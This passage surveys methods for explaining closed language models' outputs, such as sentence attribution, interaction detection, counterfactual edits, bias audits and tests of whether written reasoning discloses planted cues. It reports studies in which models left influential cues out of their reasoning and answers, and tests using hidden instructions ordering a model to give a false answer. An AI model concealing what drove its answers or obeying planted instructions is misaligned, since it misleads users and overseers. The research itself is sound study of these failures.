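Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, and call its attributions reliable and "human-aligned". Agreement with human judgement measures plausibility. Fidelity, meaning how closely the weighted sum reproduces the model's behaviour, is better evidence. Dehghani's master's thesis on the same method, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2025), compares fidelity across models, but on a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?" Those six words have only 64 subsets, so they are a much easier case than a bank's refund prompt.

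### How 32 calls can cover 98 sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found that the number of calls can be much smaller than the number of parts. Their method keeps or drops each sentence with equal chance and records the probability p of the model's original answer under each selection. It then fits a weighted sum to log(p/(1 − p)), which unlike p has no upper or lower limit. The fit minimises

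Σ_j (y_j − b₀ − Σ_i b_i z_ij)² + λ Σ_i |b_i|,

where y_j is that transformed probability for version j. The second term, known as the LASSO penalty, pushes most coefficients to exactly zero.

In one example, Llama-3-8B used a 98-sentence text to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica, and 32 ablations were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for its answer. Ordinary regression could not have determined 98 coefficients from 32 results. The penalty makes this possible when only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common in news summaries and factual questions. A legal opinion that draws a little on every clause of a contract would need more ablations.

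Random selections also make it possible to detect the repeated reason. About a quarter of the versions, or eight out of 32, lack both A and B, and denials are rare in those versions. The more often a reason is repeated, the harder it is to detect. If five sentences all give the date of the payment, only one version in 32 lacks all five on average.

ContextCite needs an interface that can return the probability of a given answer. A user who sees only text could replace that probability, p, with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the reply denies the request, and fit a logistic regression instead. This would take more calls, because one reply gives much less information than one probability. It is better to use the extra calls on new random versions of the prompt than on repeats of old ones, since new versions reduce the sampling noise and also cover more combinations.

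### Finding parts that act together

A surrogate can represent combinations if its formula has terms for them. Write x_i = 1 if part i is present and −1 if it is missing. The model for which either sentence is enough then has the exact formula

P(deny) = 0.7 + 0.2 x_A + 0.2 x_B − 0.2 x_A x_B,

and the model that needs both has

P(deny) = 0.3 + 0.2 x_A + 0.2 x_B + 0.2 x_A x_B.

The single-sentence terms are identical. The product term, called an interaction, is negative when the sentences duplicate each other and positive when they depend on each other. Terms that combine an even number of parts cancel out of Shapley values, so both models gave 0.4.

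Joint effects are hard to measure because there are so many possible combinations of parts. A prompt with 100 parts has about 75 million combinations of exactly five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few matter. It chooses which parts to mask using an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each important combination produces its own pattern of changes in the model's output across the masked prompts, and a decoding algorithm identifies the combination from this pattern. SPEX can handle about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier interaction methods could handle only around 20.

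Kang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of measuring joint effects with a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX attributes the effect to the pair.

Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a closed model, GPT-4o mini, which got a trivial variant of the trolley problem wrong 92.1% of the time. In this variant the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Shapley-based scores identified the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words. SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the well-known version of the puzzle. This explanation could be tested directly by rewording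 the puzzle with a tram and a switch to see whether the error disappears.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when a combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. In two tasks, when one part was dropped from an important combination, the remaining combination was also important more than 80% of the time on average. Gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the ones before, are good at learning this kind of structure. ProxySPEX fits them to the results of random maskings, then extracts the interaction terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

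Both methods work without access to the model's internals, but as published they need a precise score for each masked prompt. For generated answers, that score is based on the probability the model still gives the original answer, so the methods do not work directly on an interface that returns only text.

A user may only want to know which few parts of a prompt together produced the answer. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *JoPA*, treat this as an optimisation problem, in which they search for the set S of k parts with the largest joint effect, s(x) − s(x without S). The bank could try all 66 pairs of sentences in a 12-sentence prompt, and the pair A and B would stand out with an effect of 0.8. But a 60-word prompt has about 5.5 million sets of five words, so JoPA uses a probabilistic search that tries only some of them. An earlier version, *JoPA* (2024), reports tests on summaries,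 answers to questions and general instructions.

Removing A or B alone has no effect, so a search that starts with the most influential single part and adds others would not work here. Setting k to 2 would also miss the effect if a third sentence repeated the date, because removing any two sentences would change nothing. The user would then have to try sets of three.

### Testing whether the scores are right

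Researchers test attributions in two main ways. Deletion tests, like the one Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for MExGen, remove the highest-ranked parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the top k together and use the fall in the log-probability of the original answer R:

drop(k) = log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without the top k parts).

A prediction test uses the scores to forecast the output for random subsets that played no part in the fitting. SPEX and ProxySPEX report

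R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²,

where ŝ is the forecast and s̄ the average output. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. ContextCite asks only whether the forecasts put the subsets in the right order, and reports a rank correlation.

The refund example shows why one test is not enough. A correct ranking puts A and B at the top, yet deleting only the first of them leaves the denial rate at 0.9, so the ranking seems to fail at k = 1 and passes at k = 2. In the prediction test on the four versions, the equal-weight regression gets an R² of 0.67, while the Shapley values get only 0.33. Adding the Shapley values to the baseline of 0.1 gives a forecast of 0.5 with one sentence present, when the true figure is 0.9. Butler and colleagues mention earlier results in which Shapley-based scores had an R² below zero on long inputs. Shapley values are meant to divide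 up a total, so these results don't make them wrong, but a user should not add them up to predict what would happen if particular sentences were missing.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and a simple measure of similarity between each sentence and the answer. Using 64 to 256 ablations could improve ContextCite's results further. Attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so access to them does not guarantee a better ranking.

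SPEX predicted the results of 10,000 unseen maskings per input up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each part separately. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX and other methods on 1,000 unseen maskings, giving each method the same budget of α × n × log₂ n calls for n parts, with α between 2 and 8. For 100 parts, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 calls. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a LASSO fit like ContextCite's. The LASSO fit also stopped improving as the budget grew, as expected if its remaining error comes from interactions it cannot represent. With these budgets, the original SPEX beat LASSO at finding influential parts in only one of the four datasets. The generated-text experiments in both papers used Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

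Random subsets lack half of the prompt on average. A surrogate can predict the model's output well on these subsets and still be wrong when only one sentence is missing, which is usually the case a customer cares about. The bank could test the surrogate's predictions separately on versions with only one, two or three sentences removed.

The most convincing test is one where the researchers planted the cause themselves, so they knew the right answer without relying on ablation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the text a model was reading, such as an order to ignore everything else and give a false answer. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. But a planted command is an unusually strong and isolated cause, so this result does not guarantee that ContextCite can identify a weaker cause spread over several sentences.

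| Method | What it needs from the interface | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from random orders | Text is enough | 1,300 for 12 sentences and 100 orders |
| gSMILE | Text is enough | 30 or 60 in several of the thesis's tests |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given answer | 32 to 256 per answer |
| SPEX | Probability of a given answer | About 20,000 for 100 parts |
| ProxySPEX | Probability of a given answer | About 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts |

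### Training a stand-in once and using it many times

All of these methods start again with each new prompt. A bank that has to explain thousands of decisions might prefer to train a separate model once and use it to explain them all. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) describes such a method for interfaces that return only text.

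They first collect prompts and replies from the closed model and train a small network to give each pair an energy E, a number that should be low when the reply fits the prompt. Training contrasts each real pair (x, y) with false ones:

L = −log [h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′))], with h = exp(−E/τ).

Here τ is a fixed constant. Some false pairs contain a reply by a human or another model, and others combine pieces of a prompt with pieces of an unrelated reply. A second network, the interpreter, learns to select prompt sentences. Training rewards a selection if it is short, it fits a chosen sentence of the reply, and the remaining prompt sentences fit that sentence badly. Once trained, the interpreter explains new replies without further calls to the closed model.

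To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts. For a given sentence in a biography, they ran the model on the selected facts alone and then on everything except those facts, and measured how strongly each new biography implied the original sentence. If the selection is faithful, the first score should be much higher than the second.

| How the facts were selected | Gap, Llama-3.1-8B | Gap, Gemma-2-9B |
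|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| By matching words with the sentence | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, adapted to text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |

The interpreter did much better than chance and somewhat worse than LIME. When Rezaee and colleagues measured the similarity of the sentences' embeddings instead, word matching had a gap of 0.240 for Llama, while the interpreter had a gap of only 0.023. Word matching has an advantage here because biographies often repeat the facts almost word for word, but the result still casts doubt on how much the energy network learned about the model. The paper's claim that the interpreter beats the models' own selections fails for Gemma, where the model's own selections had a gap of 0.289.

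The main advantage of the method is therefore that it can use fewer calls. Training the interpreter took 20,000 calls, while LIME used 1,000 per prompt, so the interpreter uses fewer in total after 20 prompts. If a version of LIME needed only 100 calls per prompt, the interpreter would use fewer only after 200 prompts.

The bigger problem is that the attributions are observational rather than causal, as Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge. The energy network learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which replies, and a sentence can fit a reply well without having influenced it. In one example, the prompt asked GPT-4o mini why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and told it to explain as if to a five-year-old. For one sentence of the reply, the interpreter gave a weight of 0.82 to the instruction and 0.18 to the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the same case, gave 0.20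 and 0.80. Only removing each prompt sentence and running GPT-4o mini again would show which was closer. The interpreter would also keep giving the same explanations if OpenAI replaced the model behind the GPT-4o mini name.

*Explaining Black-Box Language Models* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2026) also trains an explainer once, but this explainer learns from the black-box model's responses to its selections. The explainer, a selector network, samples a small subset of the input words according to probabilities it computes, and receives a reward R based on how informative the subset is. The REINFORCE update rule moves the selector's weights in the direction R × ∇ log p(subset), so subsets that earned a high reward become more likely. This requires only the selector's gradients, not those of the model under study. After training, a single pass through the selector produces an explanation.

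Hwang and colleagues also use linguistic structure to select words, so that the chosen words form coherent groups. They report that their subsets were more informative than those from other black-box methods, and even those from methods with access to the model's gradients. The linguistic guidance makes explanations easier to read, but it could hide a model's reliance on scattered words that people wouldn't group together.

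The bank could also run an open-weight model on the same prompts and explain that model's decisions instead. It would then have direct access to probabilities and gradients, and the number of calls would hardly matter. But two models can reach the same decisions for different reasons. If they agree on 95 of 100 refund requests, one may still be relying on the payment date in the account record and the other on the apologetic tone of customers who write in late. Comparing the models' answers to complete prompts cannot reveal this difference, because the date and the tone go together in real letters.

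Removing the same parts of the prompt for both models gives better evidence. If deleting the payment date makes the open model approve but doesn't change the closed model's answer, the explanation of the open model's decision doesn't apply to the closed model. Rauba and colleagues found that word rankings agreed poorly across seven models, which is a reason to expect such mismatches, even if noise explains part of the disagreement.

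The bank could take 100 past requests, make ten random versions of each, and collect one reply per version from the closed model. These 1,000 calls would show how well the open model's denial probabilities predict the closed model's decisions on both complete and damaged prompts. A good result would justify using the open model for similar requests, but only on average. If a customer disputed a denial, the bank would still have to remove the sentences the open model ranks highest and run the closed model again.

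## What do rewritten prompts and sets of test questions reveal?

A customer who was denied a refund may care more about what would have changed the decision than about which sentence counted most. Removing "The customer paid the fee eight months ago" shows that the sentence mattered. If the bank instead changes "eight" to "two" and the model approves the request, the customer also learns that the older date counted against her. The edited version is a counterfactual prompt. It supports the contrastive explanation that the model denied the request rather than approving it because the payment was eight months old and not two.

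### Searching for a small edit

*CELL your Model* (2024) presents two methods for finding such edits with black-box access alone. Because a chat model returns text and not a label, CELL lets the user choose how to measure the contrast between two answers, for instance by whether the second contradicts the first or is less preferable. If the original prompt x gets the answer y, and an edited prompt x′ gets y′, the task is to

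minimise d(x, x′) subject to g(y, y′) ≥ δ,

where d is the size of the edit, g is the contrast between the answers and δ is the contrast that the user requires.

CELL's first algorithm is myopic, meaning it looks only one step ahead. It finds contrasts but needs many model calls. The second algorithm works within a fixed limit on calls, so it is practical for longer prompts. The CELL experiments covered open-ended text, automated red teaming (a search for prompts that make a model misbehave) and conversations in which the model's answers got worse.

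Suppose the bank has three possible edits for each of its 12 sentences. Trying each edit alone takes 36 calls, with one reply each. Trying every pair of edits to different sentences takes another 594. A myopic search would keep the best single edit and combine it with each of the 33 edits to the other sentences, for 69 calls in all. But it would fail if two sentences gave the payment date, because no single edit would change the decision.

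Searching for an edit that changes the answer also produces false discoveries when the model samples its answers. If the refund model denies the original request 80% of the time, testing 200 edits that have no effect, with one reply each, would still yield about 40 approvals. The bank should therefore sample new replies to both the original prompt and the chosen edit, and ignore the replies that led to the choice. An edit that passes this check is good evidence about this request, though it is seldom the only one that would have worked, and a sentence about a stay in hospital might also have led to an approval.

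In some later studies, the model writes the edit itself. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) prompts a model to judge a film review and then revise the review so that the model's own judgement flips. Running the model on the revised review shows whether the judgement does flip. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of asking for these edits across 20 combinations of dataset and model. Leaving the original answer in the conversation gave the most faithful edits in 12 of the 20. Asking for a rationale first tended to give smaller edits, closer to the ones people make, but these were not always the most faithful.

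### Matched pairs

The bank's auditor wants to know whether the refund model treats groups of customers differently, and one edited letter cannot settle that. A matched-pair test uses many letters, each in two versions that differ in a single attribute, such as the customer's name. If s_i(a) and s_i(b) are the scores of the two versions of letter i, the estimated effect is

(1/n) Σ_i [s_i(a) − s_i(b)].

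Suppose the bank tests 200 letters, each under both names. In 30 of them the model denies the request only under name a, in 10 only under name b, and in the other 160 the name makes no difference. The effect is (30 − 10)/200, or 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points. Using a separate sample of 200 letters for each name, with denial rates near 50%, would give a standard error of 5 points, because the letters would also differ between the samples.

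Some audits report the flip rate instead, which is 20% here. This can mislead, because a model that samples its answers will change some decisions even when the prompt stays the same. If decisions on identical letters also flipped 20% of the time, the flip rate would be no evidence of bias. The imbalance of 30 to 10 would still be evidence, since chance flips should go both ways about equally often.

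Young and Matthews (2026) measured this noise floor in an audit of medical advice, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They gave models the same cases but varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name. They then compared each patient with a White man on the same case and random seed. The larger of their two studies covered 24 configurations of 17 models. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

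The data ruled out a difference of more than one point in pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid decisions, the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so the absence of a detected effect is much weaker evidence there. Responses varied more between configurations than between patients. The reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses under one configuration and 93% under another, although the serving software and prompt format also differed. A hospital therefore could not assume that a result for one configuration applies to its own.

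An audit that uses only one name for each group cannot separate the effect of the group from that of the name, so Young and Matthews used two names per group on their own cases. They also cite a study in which different ways of signalling the same group led to different conclusions about bias, and another in which the choice between rating and ranking applicants affected results as much as demographics did.

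### Varying several factors at once

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how language models invest in start-ups. Each prompt combined a fixed business pitch with the profile of an invented founder. The profiles covered two genders, six origins, three names for each combination of gender and origin, and elite and non-elite universities in three countries. Running each of the 216 profiles 25 times took 5,400 calls for each combination of model and pitch, and the whole project took 248,400 calls.

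Because every combination appears equally often, a regression can separate the average effects of the factors:

amount = b₀ + b₁ elite + b₂ female + Σ_k c_k origin_k + e₁ China + e₂ UK + error.

Each variable is 1 if the profile has the attribute and 0 if not, and b₁ estimates how many euros an elite university adds when the other factors stay the same. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities 12,966 euros more on average. Facchini divides this gap by the standard deviation of the amounts to get d = 0.37 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.42). In tests of six models on six pitches a month later, founders from elite universities also received more on average in 33 of the 36 combinations.

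The size of d depends on how much the amounts vary, so it needs to be read alongside the gap in euros. The gap was no larger for a newer Mistral model than for an older one, but d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

A large number of calls can also make an audit seem to cover more than it does. Facchini represents each of six origins with six names, and extra repeats measure the model's response to those names more precisely but don't measure its response to other names. Facchini's stricter tests therefore treat the 36 names, not the 5,400 calls, as the independent units. Similarly, "elite" means Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and "non-elite" means the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The audit is strong evidence that models favour the first three over the second three. It is reasonable to infer that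 they favour prestigious universities in general, and testing more universities could check this.

### Letting another model design the tests

Behavioural probing with matched pairs or regressions can only test factors that the auditor already suspects. Researchers have begun to use a second language model to suggest factors to test.

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, describe a method of this kind from Google DeepMind:

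1. Gemini 2.5 Flash picks out the concepts in a prompt and proposes edits that add, remove or replace one of them.
2. The model under study answers the edited prompts, and an automatic judge marks whether each answer shows the behaviour of interest.
3. Gemini writes a list of rules, which the researchers call a constitution, about which kinds of edit work and which do not.
4. A language model uses the rules to predict the results of edits whose outcomes are already known. Gemini revises the rules in light of the wrong predictions, and the list that predicts best goes into the next round.

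The fourth step makes no further calls to the model under study, which limits the total number needed. One task was to edit arithmetic problems so that a model got them wrong but they could still be solved. Another was to get answers of fewer than 50 words, though the edit writer did not know the exact limit. Kalibhat and colleagues then tried the rules on new prompts, allowing up to four edits for each.

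| Model and task | Correct predictions, first rules | Correct predictions, final rules | Edits succeed without rules | Edits succeed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, arithmetic | 69% | 76% | 13% | 62% |
| o4-mini, arithmetic | 55% | 69% | 10% | 87% |
| GPT-5, short answers | 94% | 96% | 33% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short answers | 95% | 95% | 26% | 75% |

The rules clearly help to change a model's behaviour, but the results are more modest when the rules are used to predict it, which is a better test of whether they explain it. The final rules for o4-mini's arithmetic got three cases in ten wrong. Guessing would get about half wrong, because the researchers balanced successes and failures in the data. A few strong edits may also account for much of the rules' success, since the edited prompts became noticeably more alike in several tests.

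In the short-answer task, the method mostly found obvious rules, such as asking for a single item. This is a useful check, because the researchers knew roughly what it should find. The arithmetic rules were less predictable. Irrelevant extra variables caused GPT-5 to make errors but had little effect on o4-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models. Thirty test problems and four models from 2025 are too little evidence for Kalibhat and colleagues' conclusion, based on errors on problems with exponents, that language models in general cannot master complex algebra.

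A model that both proposes a hypothesis and tests it may choose tests that are likely to support it. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a screening model writes the question used to classify the answers before the investigation starts, and the question then stays fixed. The investigating model runs about 10 to 15 experiments, some of them meant to refute rival explanations, and reports how often the behaviour occurred before and after each edit. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) gives the hypothesis to a separate verifier that is not told how the first model arrived at it. The verifier must write both cases that could confirm the hypothesis and cases that could disprove it. Its prompts must also be realistic, because rambling in response to an instruction to ramble is not evidence that a model usually rambles.

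### When the wording changes the answer

A test question may measure something other than what the researcher intended. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added phrases such as "without generating unrelated text" to ordinary instructions to answer a question. Such a phrase should make no difference to someone who was already going to answer. The researchers combined ten adjectives ("unrelated" and nine similar ones) with eight nouns that are common in FLAN, a collection of instruction templates. They tested the resulting 80 versions on three models that had learned to follow instructions from FLAN.

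The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, scored 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Replacing "text" with one of the eight nouns lowered its score to 33.3% on average. The drop was 35 points with "questions" but only one with "answers". The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, lost just over one point on average.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the models are over-fitted to the templates and react to words that they associate with particular tasks. The scores are compatible with this, but also with other explanations. When the instruction contained the word "questions", the largest model scored about 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so many of the lost points probably came from replies that did not name an option. The model may have misunderstood the task, or known the answer but given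 it in the wrong format. Reading the replies would help to distinguish these explanations without access to the model's internals.

All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect in them is weak evidence of its size in current systems. The bank can measure the effect in its own model by writing every test question in several ways and adding the wording as a factor in the regression.

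### Different causes, same output

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for the causes of such differences inside open-weight models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They compared prompts that describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that give examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Accuracy on an antonym task differed by up to a factor of four between prompts that asked about the same words.

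An attention head is one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer. Yang and colleagues converted the output of every head into words, using the final step the model uses to score its next token. For some heads, these words described the task. One head gave "cities" for both prompting styles when the task was about capitals. Across 17 simple tasks, the two prompting styles shared 73% of these heads on average.

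To find out whether the heads affect the answer, the researchers used activation patching, copying the heads' average outputs from prompts that state the task into the bare prompt "Japan:". Accuracy rose whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads were also less active in prompts that failed, and strengthening them corrected some of the failures. These results are good evidence that the heads are one cause of the differences between prompts, but not the only one, because patching recovered between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task.

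A prompt can also activate the wrong task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" when the intended answer was the car's maker, Dodge. The Hwasong-6 example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and the country it comes from. Such examples weakened the heads for "producer" and strengthened those for "country".

An outside user could replace the missile example with "Gmail: Google", see the answer change and correctly conclude that the missile example caused the error. That is enough to repair the prompt, but the user still could not tell whether the example had weakened the intended task, strengthened a competing one or done both, because each would lead to the same wrong word. The difference matters for predicting which other prompts will fail. If the intended task was too weak, adding any clear examples should help,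 but if a competing task was too strong, the prompt needs examples that rule it out.

### From tested prompts to untested ones

How widely a test result applies depends on how the researcher chose the prompts. Suppose the bank draws 500 letters at random from last year's archive and its sorting model files all of them correctly. The model could still misfile some letters like these, and solving (1 − p)^500 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 0.6% for its error rate p, at 95% confidence. The limit does not cover letters in a language missing from the archive or letters written to trick the model. The bank also could not calculate this limit from 500 letters it had made up, because those are not a random sample of what customers send.

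Some behaviours may not appear in ordinary conversation, and an auditor who tests a model in only one format learns little about its behaviour in others. In *AuditBench* (2026), an investigating model looks for behaviours that researchers have planted in another model. Besides asking questions, the investigator can write the beginning of the other model's answer, have that model write the user's side of the conversation or have it continue a passage of plain text.

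Even on the tested prompts, two explanations can fit equally well. If every angry letter in the bank's test set contains exclamation marks, a model that recognises anger and a model that counts exclamation marks can produce identical results. The bank can tell them apart by adding angry letters without exclamation marks and cheerful letters with many. Outsiders can decide between two explanations whenever they can think of a prompt for which the explanations predict different outputs, provided they can still send it to the model. If both explanations predict the same output for every prompt, no test of this kind can separate them.

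Facchini ran into the second problem. GPT-4.1 received the same prompts under the same dated name in September 2025 and September 2026, and a joint test of the nine measured effects showed a change (p = 0.005). OpenAI might have altered the way it served the model or put a different model behind the name. Facchini could not tell which from the outputs, and had no way to send new prompts to the 2025 version.

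## Can a model's own account of its reasons be trusted?

Asking a model for its reasons takes one call, while removing or rewriting parts of the prompt can take hundreds. After the model denies a refund, the bank could ask "Why was this request denied?" and the model might reply that the customer paid the fee too long ago.

How far a model's account of its reasons can be trusted depends partly on when the model writes it. If the model writes the account after its answer, it can do so as an outsider would, by reading the letter and the decision and finding a reason that fits. Reasoning written before the answer, called the chain of thought, is part of the text from which the model computes its answer. It can therefore affect the answer, though it may leave out other things that affected it. Researchers have also asked models to report on their internal states, for instance whether their hidden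 states contain anything unusual.

### Explanations given after the answer

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, had three small models label 200 film review snippets as positive or negative and sort 200 food recall notices by type of hazard. They then asked each model for the phrases that had most influenced its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked for a version of the text that would change the answer with as few edits as possible.

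For the recall notices, the phrases the models quoted tended to match the words that experts had marked as important. Across the two tasks, the phrases had no consistent relation to importance scores computed from the models' gradients and attention. Randl and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating human explanations, and that the phrases did reasonably well in deletion tests because human explanations do too.

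The researchers then ran each model on the texts it had rewritten. For film reviews, about 95% of the rewrites by the two larger models changed the model's own label. For recall notices, the figures were only 41% and 29%. Llama 3 often replaced "salmonella" with another hazard from the same category, such as "E. coli", which left the right answer unchanged. The models were also poor at sorting the original notices, so these failures don't clearly show that the models lack self-knowledge.

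### Planting a cue

Researchers seldom know the true reason for a model's answer, so the standard test supplies one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the option that the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the model's account acknowledges the cue.

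The disclosure rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that suggested answers and similar cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the length of a model's reasoning does not show that it is complete.

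Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and more explicit cues. The average disclosure rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The number of parameters a model uses per token explained little of the variation.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the other, any matching keyword counted as acknowledgement, and three other models judged the cases with no match.

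| Cue | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The keyword rule and the stricter judge differ most clearly when the cue is a professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then present its choice as the result of its own analysis. The keyword rule counts this as disclosure, but the stricter judge may not. Scoring may also partly explain why DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young also points to the more explicit cues and possible updates to the model.

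Two weaknesses in the design affect all of these figures. Young ran each prompt only once, so some answers may have moved to the suggested option by chance, and in those cases explanations that did not mention the cue left out nothing that caused the change. The test also ignores cases in which the cue had no effect, so a model that cited the cue every time would get a perfect score.

For users of closed models, the visible answer matters more than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their answers in only 28.6%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning in 93% of cases and never in its answers. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a short answer would leave out the cue simply because the prompt asked the models to select an option and did not ask what had influenced them.

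### When models leave the influence out

A cue can also reach a model through its tools, for example when it searches a user's email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and then a question whose answer those preferences might affect. The information appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

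Disclosure counted only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, disclosure was less common when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and it was also less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

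Some of the undisclosed cases may be coincidences. Each question had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of the answers in each condition took the side the cue favoured. If models ignored tool results more often than user messages, they would also mention tool results less often in their reasoning, even if they concealed nothing. The dataset contains a cue for each side of every question, so comparing the answers given under each cue would show how often the cue changed the answer.

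Models disclose more when a cue takes some work to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026) tested eleven models with cues they had to decode, such as an arithmetic expression. The models seldom followed such a cue without mentioning it, even when they could have decoded it without writing anything down. The researchers suspect that later stages of training entrench this habit. They had not told the models to hide anything, so the result may not hold for a model with a reason to do so.

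Internal access can reveal some of what a model's text leaves out. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probing classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would use a planted cue. Classifiers applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as another language model that read the whole chain of thought.

Developers do not treat a model's written reasoning as complete. *Would this change your answer?*, a paper whose authors include Anthropic researchers, notes that the company also used tools that read hidden states for its 2026 system card on Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic used them to look for things the model had not put into words, such as awareness that it was being tested. It hedged most of these findings because there was no independent way to check them.

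### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Cue tests cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant. Counterfactual simulatability is a broader test of an explanation: whether it helps a reader to predict the model's answers to related questions. In the version set out in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a reader P sees a question x, the model's answer y and a related question x′, and predicts the answer to x′ first without the explanation e and then with it:

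ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′).

If a reader correctly predicts 70 of the refund model's decisions on 100 edited requests without an explanation, and 85 with one, the explanation improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. The predictions made without an explanation are needed as a baseline because many decisions are easy to guess. The reader can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both.

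An explanation can pass this test even if the behaviour it describes is foolish. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". If the model's explanation states this rule accurately, an auditor can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

An explanation can pass the test without naming the cause. For example, "I denied the request because the letter was apologetic" may predict decisions well even if the model used only the payment date, unless the edited requests include apologetic letters about recent payments.

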